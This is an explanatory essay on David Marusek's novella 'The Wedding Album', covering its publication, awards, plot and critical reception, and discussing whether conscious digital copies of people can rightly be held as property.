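# David Marusek's "The Wedding Album" and conscious simulations held as property

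## What is "The Wedding Album", and where did it come from?

"The Wedding Album" is a science fiction novella by the American writer David Marusek. It first appeared in the US magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* in June 1999, and a year later it won the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, a prize for short science fiction. In Marusek's future, a couple can hire a professional to record them on their wedding day as a pair of conscious digital duplicates, or "sims", each with the original's memories and mood at that moment. The main character is the sim of a bride named Anne, who keeps her much as an earlier bride would have kept a photograph. The sim outlasts both the marriage and Anne. More than a century after the wedding, a law frees some sims and leaves others the property of their owners, and an official examination has to determine which group she belongs to.

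Philosophers say that a being has moral status when its interests count for their own sake. Marusek asks whether a mind has moral status if somebody else can store, rewind or erase it. The first scene shows most of what an owner can do to such a mind.

### The newlyweds find out what they are

"The Wedding Album", in *Getting to Know You* (Marusek, 2008), begins with Anne and Benjamin posing beside a table of wedding presents in Benjamin's townhouse. The simographer, who makes these recordings, has set her timer and left the room. They are supposed to keep still, not touch, and think happy thoughts. Then a head in goggles comes through the wall, remarks that this one is the keeper, and withdraws. Benjamin goes to see what is happening but cannot grasp the door handle. Outside, the band starts the first waltz, which Anne chose, and she is amazed that the party has started without them. Benjamin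 reaches out to dance with her, and his arms go through her in a burst of digital noise.

A dozen people in goggles walk in through the wall, including another Anne and another Benjamin, who has cake frosting on his lapel. The posing Benjamin works it out first and says, "We're the sims!" The guests laugh, and he laughs too, guessing correctly that his sims always say that. Anne takes longer. When a guest shows her the bridal bouquet, a little wilted, she understands that the living bride has already thrown it. She offers her own still-perfect bouquet but cannot let go, because the flowers are joined to her palm at a seam.

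Marusek calls the copy simply "Anne", both before and after this point, and calls the living woman "the other Anne". Readers therefore take the sim for the bride for about a page before learning otherwise, and by then it is a little hard to think of her as a picture. From here on, this report calls them the living Anne and the sim Anne, and does the same for Benjamin.

A sim is made by a casting, which records the room as well as the people, so the sim Anne has simulated presents she cannot open and a simulated mirror that shows no reflection. The casting also records mood, which is why the simographer asked for happy thoughts. The sim Anne feels "gleeful horror" when her hand goes through a parcel, and the missing reflection leaves her "happily disappointed". She has the happiness the living Anne felt at the instant of recording, and nothing that happens to her in the scene can lessen it.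 The remark about the keeper also suggests that the simographer had other castings of the couple to choose from, though nobody mentions what became of them.

When the visitors have had enough, they shelve the sims, which means switching them off and putting them away. This happens at the end of the scene, when the lights dim and the sim Anne's thoughts break up in the middle of her happiest day. A shelved sim keeps what it has learned since its casting and can pick up from there when it wakes. Resetting erases what the sim has learned and returns it to the moment of casting, so it wakes believing it is the person who posed and has to discover the truth again.

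The living Anne has about three dozen sims of herself, the youngest aged twelve, and they have told her that those first moments are the worst part of being a sim. They made her promise never to reset them. She has kept the promise, partly because she never knew when she might wake up as a sim herself. Her worry is sound, because the woman and the copy share the same past until the timer clicks, and neither can tell by looking inward which of them she is about to be.

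Deleting a sim destroys it for good, and the living Anne, who has made no promise not to do it, does it when she sees a reason. Sometimes a casting catches her in a bad mood and leaves the sim with a guilt or despair it cannot get over. The Annes have agreed that it is kinder to delete such a sim at once. So when the living Anne asks the sim Anne "Well?" during the reception, she is asking whether to keep her or delete her. The sim Anne answers that she will be okay. The living Anne also says that she needs this one to work out, and the sim Anne replies, "I'm your wedding day." Both women treat the exchange as sisterly, and the living Anne calls all her sims "sister". The sim Anne's answer is a form of consent, but a peculiar one, because she gives it to the person who will destroy her if she says no, a few minutes into her existence and in a mood that somebody else arranged.

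### A graphic designer in Fairbanks

Marusek was born in Buffalo, New York, in 1951, took a degree in cultural anthropology in California, and moved to Alaska in 1973, according to *David Marusek* (2017), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. He spent most of his working life as a graphic designer in Fairbanks and taught graphic design at the university there. He started writing every day in 1986. He first wrote literary short stories, largely about his divorce. He told the Alaskan writers' blog 49 Writers, in *A “literature of epic proportions”*, that he sent them to *The New Yorker* and similar magazines but never sold one. He then worked on a science fiction novel for more than six years without getting close to finishing it.

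Marusek got into print through Clarion West, a six-week workshop in Seattle that he attended in 1992, where about twenty students each write a new story every week. Gardner Dozois, the editor of *Asimov's*, bought a piece of about 1,500 words from him on the spot, and *Playboy* took another a month later.

Marusek told the Swedish bookseller SF-Bokhandeln that from 1994 he worked almost without a break on a single imagined future (*David Marusek 2009*, 2009). "We Were Out of Our Minds with Joy" (1995) was the first story set in it, and three more followed before "The Wedding Album". One of those, "Cabbages and Kale", came out four months before the novella and already uses digital copies of people. A politician sends out copies of himself to cast votes and answer journalists for him, and they begin to spout extremist opinions that he does not hold. "The Wedding Album" applies much the same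 device to a marriage. The stories eventually led to a novel, *Counting Heads* (2005), which took Marusek over six years, and its sequel, *Mind Over Ship* (2009).

In *Interview David Marusek VO*, the French science fiction site ActuSF asked Marusek about the self-aware machines in *Counting Heads*. He answered that he is a materialist. He said that the brain produces the mind, that the brain is a kind of machine, and that people who understood how it works should be able to duplicate its functions in some other material. He was not talking about sims, but they rest on the same assumption. If a mind is what a brain does, then a good enough recording of a brain also has a mind when it is running.

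### From an opera box to an album

Marusek usually starts from an image he jotted in a notebook and left alone for some years. He described the one behind this story in Locus' *David Marusek* (2000), an interview from July 2000, the month he received the Sturgeon Award. In it, a man stands on a balcony like a box at the opera. In the other boxes he sees himself at younger and older ages, ten years apart from one box to the next. He realises that he must be one of these things too, whatever they are, and that his own box is his wedding day.

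Much of this survives. The ring of boxes has become Anne's album, with its Annes from age twelve upward, and the man's realisation has become Benjamin's outburst in front of the guests. But by 1996, when Marusek took a draft to the Milford writers' workshop in England, the story centred on the wife instead. The change gave Marusek a character with more to lose by discovering that she was a copy. Benjamin jokes about being a copy and quickly gets over it, whereas Anne has dreaded since childhood that she would one day realise she was no longer herself.

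Marusek had trouble with the middle of the story. He showed one version to his writers' group in Fairbanks, but it "just didn't sit well", as he told Locus, so he threw it out and wrote another. In a note to the story, which the critic Adam Roberts quotes in Strange Horizons, Marusek estimates that it took him more than a year of work and four years of revision. He would therefore have started it in the mid-1990s, around the time he was building the shared future.

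Marusek knew he had left parts of the story unresolved and meant to return to them in the novel. One was the fate of Cathy, a minor character last heard of in a cabin in Siberia. He returned to her in a short story, "A Boy in Cathyland" (2001). The reviewer Sauve, in *David Marusek*, expects readers of the novella to dislike what they learn there.

### Reprints, prizes and a film that did not happen

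Dozois did more than anyone to keep the novella in print. He edited the magazine that first ran it, then reprinted it in his annual *The Year's Best Science Fiction* in 2000, in *Supermen* (2002), and in *The Best of the Best* (2005), a selection from twenty years of the annual. Robert Silverberg included it in *Nebula Awards Showcase 2001*, and James Patrick Kelly and John Kessel in *Rewired* (2007). It is also in Marusek's own collection, *Getting to Know You*, published by Subterranean Press in 2007 and in paperback by Del Rey the next year. A page of his blog, Counting Heads' *First Reader's Draft* (2007), lists the story among the contents of a Czech anthology, and Author Wars' *The Wedding Album* lists a printing in the third issue of the electronic magazine *Forever*. When Marusek published the novella as an e-book in 2012, he counted about a dozen reprints and five translations, and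 wondered on his blog (Counting Heads, 2012) whether everyone who was going to read it had already done so.

Two of the anthologies have themes, which show where their editors thought the story belonged. *Supermen* is subtitled *Tales of the Posthuman Future*. Posthumans are the beings who might succeed us once people alter their genes or merge with machines, a prospect that Marusek has called one of his pet themes. Anne, a bride who cannot unwrap her own presents, is an odd fit for that book. *Rewired* is a "post-cyberpunk" anthology. Cyberpunk was the science fiction of the 1980s about hackers and computer networks, and the "post" covers later writers who used its technology for other purposes. Both books therefore classify the story by its technology, as a tale about what computers may do to the human species. The publicity for the stand-alone edition, which Fantastic Fiction reproduces,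 instead presents it as a love story, with the line "Till deletion do us part". Neither label has much to do with property, which is central to the plot by the end.

Reference works disagree about the story's prizes, but its Sturgeon Award and Nebula nomination are certain. James Gunn, Kij Johnson and Frederik Pohl, with help from Andros Sturgeon, chose the Sturgeon winner from a list of finalists drawn up by some two dozen reviewers and editors. Gunn presented the award at the University of Kansas on July 7, 2000, as reported in Locus' *Campbell, Sturgeon Awards Winners* (2000). Members of the American science fiction writers' association vote on the Nebulas, and Locus' *1999 Nebula Awards Final Ballot* (2000) lists "The Wedding Album" as one of six novellas. It lost to Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", later the basis of the film *Arrival*. Silverberg (2001) printed both stories in *Nebula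 Awards Showcase 2001*. They did not compete for the Sturgeon because Chiang's story dates from 1998 and the jury was judging work from 1999.

The novella did not win a Locus Award, which the readers of *Locus* decide by poll, although SF Encyclopedia's *Marusek, David* credits it with one. Science Fiction Awards Database's *David Marusek* lists it in a tie for eleventh place, and the database is more reliable on this point because the foundation that publishes *Locus* helps to run it. Nor was the novella a finalist for the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on, although Author Wars lists a Hugo nomination. The convention's own count, in Chicon 2000's *Hugo Award Top Nominations* (2000), shows that 21 members nominated it, which could explain the confusion. That put it tenth, and the last places on the ballot went to novellas with 28 nominations.

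Readers of *Asimov's* ranked the story sixth among the magazine's novellas of the year. It also received nominations from a CompuServe discussion forum and, for the translation, from Japanese fans. A small expert jury liked it best, while larger groups of voters liked it well enough but preferred several others. Its standing has grown since, and by 2007 Marusek thought it was probably his most popular work.

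In March 2006 Dave Itzkoff praised the novella in *The New York Times*, and film people began writing to Marusek to ask about the rights. Focus Features, a division of Universal Pictures, agreed in 2007 to buy an option, meaning the exclusive right to purchase the film rights within a set time. Marusek signed that November, days before Hollywood's writers went on strike. In 49 Writers' *Adapting “The Wedding Album”*, he said that the contract ran to 35 pages. He managed to keep most of his characters' names for use elsewhere but had to give up the film rights to several words he had coined, among them "free-range people", for humans who are neither clones nor heavily engineered. The option ran until August 2009, and no film has appeared. Marusek understood that studios exercise fewer than one option in a hundred. He also asked to see the screenplay, and came to think that asking was probably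 a mistake, because the script used his story as the starting point for a completely different one.

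## What happens to Anne, Benjamin and their sims?

At the end of the wedding reception the sim Anne has good reason to feel safe, because the living Anne has decided to keep her and has never reset a sim in her life. But in the next scene of the novella, as Silverberg reprinted it, somebody has reset the sims. They are back in their pose, with Benjamin leaning in for a kiss and Anne putting him off, and neither remembers the goggles, the guests or the wilted bouquet.

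### The fourth anniversary

Anne's father comes through the wall to prepare them, and Benjamin shouts once more that they must be the sims. The party outside is for the couple's fourth wedding anniversary. Nobody needs goggles any more, so the sim Anne cannot tell living people from sims and suspects a practical joke until the living Anne walks in, exhausted and very pregnant. The sim Benjamin dances a jig when he sees her, and the living Benjamin looks embarrassed. The sim Anne is pleased too, but puzzled, because she knows neither of them wanted children.

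The living Anne admits that she now resets her sims. She does it "to keep you fresh", a phrase the sim recognises as Benjamin's, since he thinks of sims as fixed souvenirs rather than people with lives to get on with. When the sim protests, the living Anne, who evidently cannot stand to see her own happiest day, threatens to delete her on the spot and jeers at her white gown and her grin.

The sim keeps her memory because the living Benjamin quarrels with his wife. He jokes that a sim has no more say in such things than his shoes do, and his wife asks whether he sees her that way too. With guests in the room, he promises never to reset the wedding sims again. He makes the promise to his wife, not the sim, and mainly to end the argument, but he keeps it for a very long time. The sim Benjamin takes the living man's side throughout, and when the sim Anne complains afterwards, he says he was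 only agreeing with himself.

### Housecleaning

The story then turns from the sims to the living Benjamin, now called Ben, as he comes home from work in Seattle a few years later. He has a small son, Bobby, and a nanny. He learns that Anne has checked herself out of a psychiatric clinic against her doctor's advice. His proxy, a disposable copy of himself that he made that morning to take his calls, already knew but did not think the news worth interrupting a contract negotiation. Ben deletes the proxy without either of them giving it a thought, then makes another to find a new clinic.

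Upstairs, Anne is clearing out her album. A sim of her from the day she graduated from college watches her delete the junior prom, the school play and a souvenir chip with a young Cathy on it. The graduate argues that the sims belong to her as much as to Anne, and offers to look after them until Anne recovers. Anne deletes her, and soon afterwards deletes all the remaining files. Ben shouts "Countermand!", but the command does nothing because he has no rights over his wife's files.

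Anne has set aside one chip, which contains a sim of her mother, Geraldine. The family meant to record Geraldine saying goodbye but recorded her at the moment of death instead. Whenever somebody plays the chip, she wakes thirsty and in pain, asks to be deleted, and dies again. Anne promises to delete her if she will describe what she sees as she dies. This time Geraldine sees a tiny dappled pony. Anne decides to hold out for something better and puts the chip away to try again. The scene is especially cruel because Anne keeps Geraldine against her wishes, even though she destroys another sim who pleads for the others.

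She has also removed herself from the recordings that she and Ben made together. In the sim of Bobby's birth, Ben stands holding the baby beside an empty bed. The label dates the birth to 2048, which puts the wedding around 2044. The wedding sims escape only because Bobby had got hold of their chip, the nanny took it from him, and Ben happened to have it in his pocket.

### New Year's Eve, 2197

The sim Anne next sees the living room come apart around her and reassemble, layer by layer. She assumes this is what deletion feels like, but Ben is upgrading her. She comes to in a lecture hall among hundreds of Benjamins, seated in order of age, with nine ancient ones along the back wall. Those at the front raise their arms and announce, not quite in unison, that they are the sims, and the rest applaud loudly. Sauve, in *Getting to Know You, David Marusek*, says the novella has at least one scene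 that is as hilarious as it is spectacular, and this could well be such a scene.

About a century and a half after the wedding, a radiant messenger, whom Marusek calls the éminence grise, announces in the hall that slavery ends at midnight. Sims who pass an examination will become free citizens and move to Simopolis, a digital society of their own. The living Ben, now an old man in red pantaloons, complains from the stage about the loss of his property.

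The sim Anne notices that she is the only Anne in the hall. The other women are partners Ben had after her, and she doesn't know them. She can now touch things, and she finally lets go of her bouquet, but her unshakable happiness is gone. She feels guilty and pessimistic, "in short, almost herself", though her face still has its bridal smile.

The older Benjamins soon carry off the sim Benjamin to join their club. Ben's former partners crowd into the simulated living room to meet the sim Anne, his first wife, and ask her whether he always snored and always drank. When one of them asks why she did it, Anne has no idea what the woman means. A doxie, apparently a sexual companion made to order with Anne's face, is about to enjoy telling her when a sim of Cathy appears at the door and takes Anne away.

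### Cathy's account

The door leads to "Cathyland", a Siberian valley that thousands of Cathy sims have reproduced down to the cells of the wildflowers. The living Cathy has settled in the real valley, in a sagging log cabin with a vegetable garden. She is the oldest woman the sim Anne has ever seen. Anne's inlaid tea table and Anne's mirror, which Ben gave her, stand among the boxes of provisions.

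Cathy says she noticed Anne's illness at college and took it for eccentricity. It grew worse after the wedding. Doctors diagnosed severe chronic depression and tried drugs, shock therapy and psychoanalysis without success, then altered the serotonin receptors in her brain, which seemed to steady her. One day she vanished, and she turned up a week later, pregnant. Nobody ever found out who the father was. This history explains the living Benjamin's expression at the anniversary party while his sim danced.

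The living Anne spent the following years in and out of clinics. She died by assisted suicide shortly before Bobby's sixth birthday, having told him she was going out to find him a pony, the same animal that Geraldine saw. Bobby left home at thirteen.

Cathy blames Ben for much of this. She says he could not tolerate weakness in other people and was too proud to divorce. The sim Anne assumes that Ben destroyed all her sisters. Cathy says he denied it and that she tended to believe him, and readers know, unlike either woman, that he was telling the truth. Cathy's general charge is harder to dismiss, since Ben spent the evening of the housecleaning wanting his wife out of the house by nightfall.

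The sim Anne asks Cathy to take the smile off her face. Cathy is afraid the edit would give her two noses, because sims this early are too simple for modern editing tools. Anne sees a beaming bride in a crone's hut in the mirror. Then news arrives of riots in the regional capital, and Cathy sends her home.

### The living Ben asks about his marriage

Ben visits her there. He is 178 and proud that 85 percent of his body is original, but he coughs so badly that she has to pat him on the back. When he asks what this place is, she tells him it is their home, and he supposes he must have sold it. He does remember the blue vase, because he threw it into Puget Sound with Anne's ashes. Bobby, who never forgave his mother and hated Ben, is probably dead as well. He joined a convoy of colony ships that stopped transmitting ten years ago.

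Before the sim Anne leaves for Simopolis and turns into somebody else, Ben wants her to tell him what the two of them were like. He suggests starting with what they did yesterday. For her, yesterday is the day before the wedding, and she answers easily. They went to see Karl and Nancy about the awning. Ben asks who Karl and Nancy were. She tells him about the car, an emerald-green Nissan Empire, and about dinner. His favourite dish was stuffed pork chops, and he is delighted because it still is. As she talks, his own memories start coming back, and he asks many questions before he falls asleep. She goes on describing the marriage to an empty room after he has vanished.

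A photograph would have been no use to Ben, because it can remind its owner of Great-Uncle Karl only if the owner still knows who Karl was, and Ben does not. Anne's sim can tell him, and by this time almost no one else could do it as well. The original Anne has died, and she wiped her own album first. Cathy's account is mostly of the illness. The older Benjamins, as the sim Benjamin later explains, all lost Anne and had to carry on without her. Only the two sims on the wedding chip know the marriage purely as something to look forward to. Ben therefore owns the keepsake that holds the one good memory of the life it records, but he has to ask Anne's sim for that memory.

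In his headnote for Silverberg's anthology, Marusek says he was fascinated by the image of an artificial man, made as a wedding memento, whose mind somebody has "combed" for memories before throwing him out. Ben's visit is a gentle version of that. He is courteous, even tender, and reminds Anne that he kept his promise never to reset her. But he takes what he came for and does not ask what she might want. Remembering leaves her as low as before, and she wishes for her own Benjamin.

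### Midnight

The messenger examines the sim Anne, and she fails, so she remains Ben's property. When the sim Benjamin returns, she is lying on the sofa, unable to lift an arm. The other Bens have built him a modern body that can eat, dream and get drunk, and he arrives in both the new body and the old one. He says they could make one for her too and patch her personality with pieces of Ben's other partners. She tells him to go to Simopolis alone, but he deletes the new body instead.

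He carries her to the place by the window where they posed for the simographer, and after a while the mood of the casting comes back. They work out that it is so strong because the recording caught them a moment before a kiss, and the anticipation is in their code. Minutes after wanting to die, she is ecstatic. He proposes that they stay on the spot for good, like the couple on top of a wedding cake, and let the citizens of Simopolis come and pull up chairs. She laughs that they will be freaks, and then the lights go down.

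The living Ben wakes a little after eight to find his heating off. The clones who do much of the world's service work have risen up, joined by plenty of ordinary people, and are going from home to home destroying the computers. Ben guesses that clones, who rank just above sims, don't want to accept sims as equals. His neighbour, whom he never liked, lies in a pool of blood. Ben had been asking a sim about pork chops that same afternoon, but he joins in destroying the computers. He stirs the paste that runs his household with a dinner knife, scrapes it into the sink, watches it burn with more glee than he has felt since boyhood, and sets off upstairs with a hammer.

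### The exhibit

The sims next wake more than three hundred years later. There has been a war, the world government that freed the sims no longer exists, and the law forbids artificial personalities, though not ones as primitive as these. Two bald youngsters, Treese and a boy she calls Benji, are taking an inventory of the wedding presents. They carry extra brain tissue in rolls around their waists, and the boy, who owns the chip, is running the sims on this tissue. He points at the sim Benjamin and says, "But that's me," because he is Ben, who is now some five hundred years old but looks about twelve.

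Treese, who deals in antiques, can find only six other recordings of this kind, and museums are already making offers. Benji is uneasy about putting himself on show, so she suggests editing or replacing the groom.

The sim Benjamin begs Anne to come back to the spot and have "a tiny honeymoon". Marusek writes in his headnote that Ben's wish for one last moment of sweetness guided him through many rewrites, but Anne refuses it. She steps onto the spot, feels the happiness starting, and steps off again. She says her husband vowed to take her for better or for worse but cares only about the better. She chooses to be unhappy and asks him to delete her.

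He first deletes a pillow to make sure she understands that deletion is permanent, then decides to go with her. As a diversion, he turns a message disc on the wall into a giant head of the éminence grise, which splits in two and announces a new conquest of humanity. While the youngsters panic, Anne kisses him and orders all files deleted. The room begins to glow. Then the boy shouts "Countermand!", as he did at his wife in the media room some four and a half centuries earlier, but this time the files belong to him.

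The last page repeats the first, with alterations. Anne is unconditionally happy again. Benjamin's suit, charcoal at the wedding, is now powder blue, which puzzles her for a moment. A bald boy puts his head through the wall and says it is opening time. Benjamin stares at his hands, as he always does, but now he says "I'm the groom!" The wall bursts like a bubble and reveals a gallery of alcoves and statues stretching to the horizon, with strangers outside pointing at them. Anne takes it for a prank. He leans in to kiss her, and she turns away, because there will be plenty of time for that later.

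Ben has finally broken his promise, and somebody has altered the groom so that he no longer discovers what he is. Marusek does not say whether these are the two sims who gave the order or duplicates of them, and they could be either, since Benji had been making copies when they woke. The joke about the wedding cake has come true, including the visitors. The scene is worse to read because nobody in it is suffering.

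### What the critics made of it

Most critics have described the novella by its first half. R. Emmet Sweeney, in *A Review of: Getting to Know You*, calls it an investigation into the future of memory, in which a digital memory witnesses "the dissolution of her real self". Ben's visit is the best evidence for this reading, but "witnesses" is too strong. The sim Anne sees a few bad minutes at a party and hears the rest from Cathy a century and a half later, while readers see the housecleaning themselves. Dave Itzkoff, in a *New York Times* sentence reproduced by Fantastic Fiction, also overstates what the sims see. He found the story ominous and surprisingly moving, with the newlyweds "fated to watch" their living counterparts, their marriage and civilization itself decay over the centuries. The sims are switched off for nearly all of that time, and the living Ben gets younger instead of decaying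 and keeps the chip.

John Clute, in the SF Encyclopedia, reads the story as being about isolation. In his reading, those cut off in Marusek's future live in a claustrophobic, windowless little universe, where the sims must re-enact a wedding day without apparent end. This fits the last page very well but the middle less well, because after the fourth anniversary nobody resets the sims until the museum opens, and Anne has time to learn what happened to her and form a view of it. Clute also means isolation in a legal sense, as a thin partition between full citizens and those the system has cast out. The sim Anne is among the outcasts once she fails the test.

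Speculiction's *Review of The Wedding Album by David Marusek* (2014) focuses more on the many copies. It compares them to pieces of a shattered mirror and describes their chaos as more convincing than the order of the digital copies in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Boomtron's *Getting to Know You by David Marusek Review* (2007) contrasts the couple's one perfect moment with the rest of their lives and some 450 years of history.

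Adam Roberts makes the most serious complaint, writing in Strange Horizons that the story is too long for its main theme. He suspects that Marusek had reread his own pages too often to notice where they dragged. He is right about some of them, since the partners' questions about snoring go on for a while and Ben's evening with the rioters takes up several pages without Anne. Roberts still thinks the first half "very powerfully done", and compares the sims to the figures on Keats's Grecian urn, full of anticipation and unable to move.

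However, Roberts takes the theme to be a marriage seen by the sims made as its souvenirs, and his plot summary leaves out the law, the test and the museum. The messenger arrives a little over a third of the way through the story, and the examination comes about two-thirds of the way through. If the story ended where Roberts stops admiring it, it would keep the marriage but lose the question of whether anybody may own the bride. The Kirkus review of the anthology *Rewired* gives Marusek's story one sentence, which is about the ethical problems that virtual people would pose. Even the riot bears on the question of ownership, because it ends the government that freed the sims and leaves Ben in possession of the chip.

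## Why does the law in the story leave Anne as property?

The world government of 2197 frees many sims but still lets one mind own another. Its messenger tells the hall of Benjamins that he has come to proclaim "the end of human slavery", which covers only sims that count as human. From midnight, any sim that passes the Lolly Shear Human Cognition Test will count as human and receive citizenship, a bill of rights, ten shares of stock and a home in Simopolis. Nobody may then store, reset or delete that sim without an order from a board of law. A sim that fails does not count as human, so the law does not treat owning it as slavery, and its owner may keep it.

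### Chattels

The names in the decree come from the history of slavery. The messenger acts under the Chattel Conventions, which are part of a Fair Labor Treaty. A chattel is a piece of movable property, and American slave codes put people in that class. Manumission comes from the Latin for letting somebody go from one's hand. Roman masters manumitted slaves one at a time, for whatever reasons they liked, and slavery continued around the people they freed. The word suits Manumission Day because individuals leave the class of property while the class itself survives, although most people would call a release that a government forces on owners abolition or emancipation.

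A reader's 2014 blog post, *Self-aware weddings*, describes the sims as "treated worse than slaves", since their owners can throw them away like email and quickly make more. The comparison holds up because slaveholders could sell or kill people, but a sim's owner can also reset it to its wedding day, erasing its memory of everything since.

The living Ben thinks the owners are the injured party and wants to know who will compensate him. His demand has a historical precedent. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had owned. In Marusek's story, the freed sims get the stock and the owners get nothing, which is arguably fairer.

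Ben also argues that the sims are his because people like him made them. But making a person does not usually make someone their owner. Parents, for example, do not own their children. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence and whether their minds run on neurons or silicon.

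Neither principle applies if Ben is right that the sims "model human experience" without living it, because a sim and a person would then not have the same conscious experience. His evidence is poor, though. He says that he resets his sims as he resets his clocks, and that his clocks don't complain, but the sims in the living Anne's album complained until she promised never to reset them. Ben weakens the comparison himself when he ends his speech by asking his sims to remember an old man and call occasionally.

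Ben's best argument is that computing capacity is limited. The government estimates that there are three hundred thousand trillion sims and other artificial minds, and Ben says that running them all at once will use up every computer and network, leaving living people short. He may well be right, because Cathy's sims are already fighting for computing power that afternoon. But a shortage is a reason to ration what everybody gets, and it doesn't give Ben ownership of the sims who go without.

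### The medallions

The sim Anne has no more sympathy than Ben for minds that rank below her own. One of the older Benjamins has hung a blue disk with a small bald face on her wall to take messages. He says it flunked the Lolly Shear test, so she and her husband may copy it, delete it or do whatever else they want with it. The disk copies itself until hundreds of faces cover the walls, announces that it owns the place, and threatens to delete her for trespassing. When the copying resumes after Ben's visit, she tells the faces that they are not people and that she will have them destroyed. "You're not people either," they screech. The messenger then arrives to examine her and soon establishes that she is not a person in law.

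It is a good joke, but an awkward one for readers who want to free Anne and would happily leave the medallions where they are. They may wince when the living Anne says "I'll delete you right now" but not when the simulated Anne threatens the medallions. The medallions boast and hold grudges, and they may even be able to pretend, since the house is not theirs. The simographer copied Anne from a woman who could suffer, so when she cries out, the cause is presumably the same as it was in the living Anne. Nobody copied the medallions from anyone, and Marusek shows them only from the outside. That is a reason to be unsure about them, but it hardly justifies Anne's threat.

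### The examination

The messenger asks Anne to assume "an attitude most conducive to processing", and she lies down on the sofa. He begins by reading her architecture, which feels to her like someone brushing the knots out of her hair. He reports that she is an accurate mapping of a human nervous system, with a mood disorder that he cannot repair.

The messenger then asks Anne to describe the exchange of vows. She starts haltingly but speaks more easily as one memory brings back another, from putting on her grandmother's gown in the downstairs guest room to the shower of rice at the end. The messenger listens closely. He calls directed memory a hallmark of "human sentience" and praises hers for its clarity and range. He is using "sentience" loosely, since nothing he asks her concerns pleasure or pain.

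Next the messenger asks Anne to suppose that Benjamin had answered the officiant with "For better, sure, but not for worse." Anne objects that he didn't say that. The messenger explains that imagination is a cornerstone of self-awareness, and asks for a little story about what might have happened. She understands and is desperate to comply, but whenever she pictures Benjamin at the altar, he opens his mouth and says "I do", and the harder she tries, the more it hurts. The messenger asks for just one thing she might have said, and she cannot think of any.

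He rules that her awareness, "although beautiful in its own right", does not qualify her as human. Article D of the Chattel Conventions therefore makes her the legal property of the recording's registered owner. The examiners also blur each candidate's memory of the questions, so Anne knows afterwards that she failed but cannot say what was wrong with the test.

The ruling amounts to this argument:

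1. Anyone may own a being that is not human.
2. An artificial being is human only if it passes the Lolly Shear test.
3. To pass, it must be able to imagine events that did not happen.
4. The sim Anne cannot do this.
5. Therefore she is not human, and Ben owns her.

The other results in the story give little reason to trust the test. The doxie with Anne's face passed and found it easy. A college-aged sim of Cathy failed, along with others of her generation. The older Cathys call them "regrettably nonhuman" and have not decided what to do with them. The living Cathy was presumably as human at twenty as she was at fifty, but the quality of the recordings changed in between.

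### Can Anne imagine things?

Anne imagines a good deal elsewhere in the novella. A few minutes after her casting, she tells the living Anne that if it's always like this, she'll be terrific. At the fourth anniversary, she works out that if somebody resets her, the visitors will come back and she won't know that they have. This requires her to picture her own mind without something it now knows, which is surely harder than changing a line in a wedding. On the evening she fails, she laughs at the idea of becoming a freak on show to the citizens of Simopolis.

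The messenger asks Anne what she would do if Benjamin refused the "for worse" half of his vow. Three centuries later, she no longer remembers the question, but she gives her best answer to it when she leaves Benjamin standing by the window because he wants only the "better" half.

Some evidence supports the messenger. When Cathy asks about her plans for Simopolis, Anne's thoughts become muddled, and she notices that the past is clear to her but the future confuses her. Ben's upgrade may have damaged something, since she foresaw the consequences of resetting before the upgrade. When she leaves Benjamin, she is judging what he has done, whereas the messenger wanted her to rewrite an event that she remembers in detail and exists to commemorate.

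Anne's deficit looks real, but it is narrow and seems to come and go with her mood. The messenger tested her with a single question at the end of a terrible day. She might have passed if she had been across the room, on the spot by the window. Her failure was therefore most likely a false negative, meaning that she has the ability and the test missed it.

### People who cannot imagine

Even if the messenger was right, some living people have trouble imagining things too. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) studied five people whose hippocampus, a structure critical for remembering one's own past, was damaged on both sides of the brain. They asked these patients and ten matched controls to describe ten imagined scenes in as much detail as they could. Seven were ordinary settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three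 were events that might happen to them, such as something over the next weekend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.54 and the controls 45.06. The patients mostly reported separate images that did not join up into a place.

Anne's trouble is different, because these patients had lost much of their past as well. Hassabis and colleagues suspect that remembering and imagining both depend on building a coherent scene in the mind. If so, an accurate copy of a human brain that can remember a wedding so vividly should be able to imagine a slightly different one, which is another reason to distrust the result. Inspecting a brain also doesn't settle what a person can do. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, point out that one of the five patients, P01, imagined as well as the controls did, even though he had lost half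 the volume of both hippocampi.

Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, tested something closer to what the messenger asks. They gave six patients and ten controls a story about a man named Noel and his pilot friend, who are in a plane crash. Each participant had to change something that happened earlier in the day and tell what would have followed, twice, with a different change each time. Every patient managed both, and all their versions were coherent, logical and new, although the patients tended to avoid changes that required picturing a scene in space. Mullally and Maguire could not ask the patients to change events in their own lives, because the patients did not remember enough of those events. The messenger asks Anne only about her own life, so a candidate who could imagine a stranger's wedding going differently, but not her own, would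 fail his test.

When somebody asked the amnesic patient HM in 1992 what he would do tomorrow, he replied "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, a review of this research. Anne gives a similar answer when Cathy asks for her plans, supposing she will need to ask Benjamin. Neither reply would impress the messenger, yet nobody concluded that HM's doctors might own him. The law in the story would not allow that either, because living people do not have to take the test. Ben is therefore exempt, although he no longer knows who Karl and Nancy were, does not recognise his own living room, and would probably have failed the memory question.

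### Suffering

Ben and the messenger disagree about which beings are human, but both assume that only a human is safe from ownership. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish two traits that people usually link to moral status, sentience and sapience. Sentience is the capacity for felt experience, such as pain. Sapience is a set of higher abilities that includes self-awareness and responding to reasons. The Lolly Shear test checks only for sapience, so a dog would fail it, even though most people think that a dog's pain matters.

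If sentience is the standard for moral status, Anne meets it while failing the messenger's test. Her head starts to hurt as she tries to answer, and the pain throbs like a toothache. At the end she clutches her head and says she feels worse than ever. The messenger does not dispute this. He says he is sorry and suggests that she ask her owner, Ben, to delete her if she finds existence undesirable. A being's capacity to suffer does not by itself mean that no one may own it, since dogs have owners, but it does limit how the owner may treat it. Article D, as the messenger applies it, puts no such limit on Ben.

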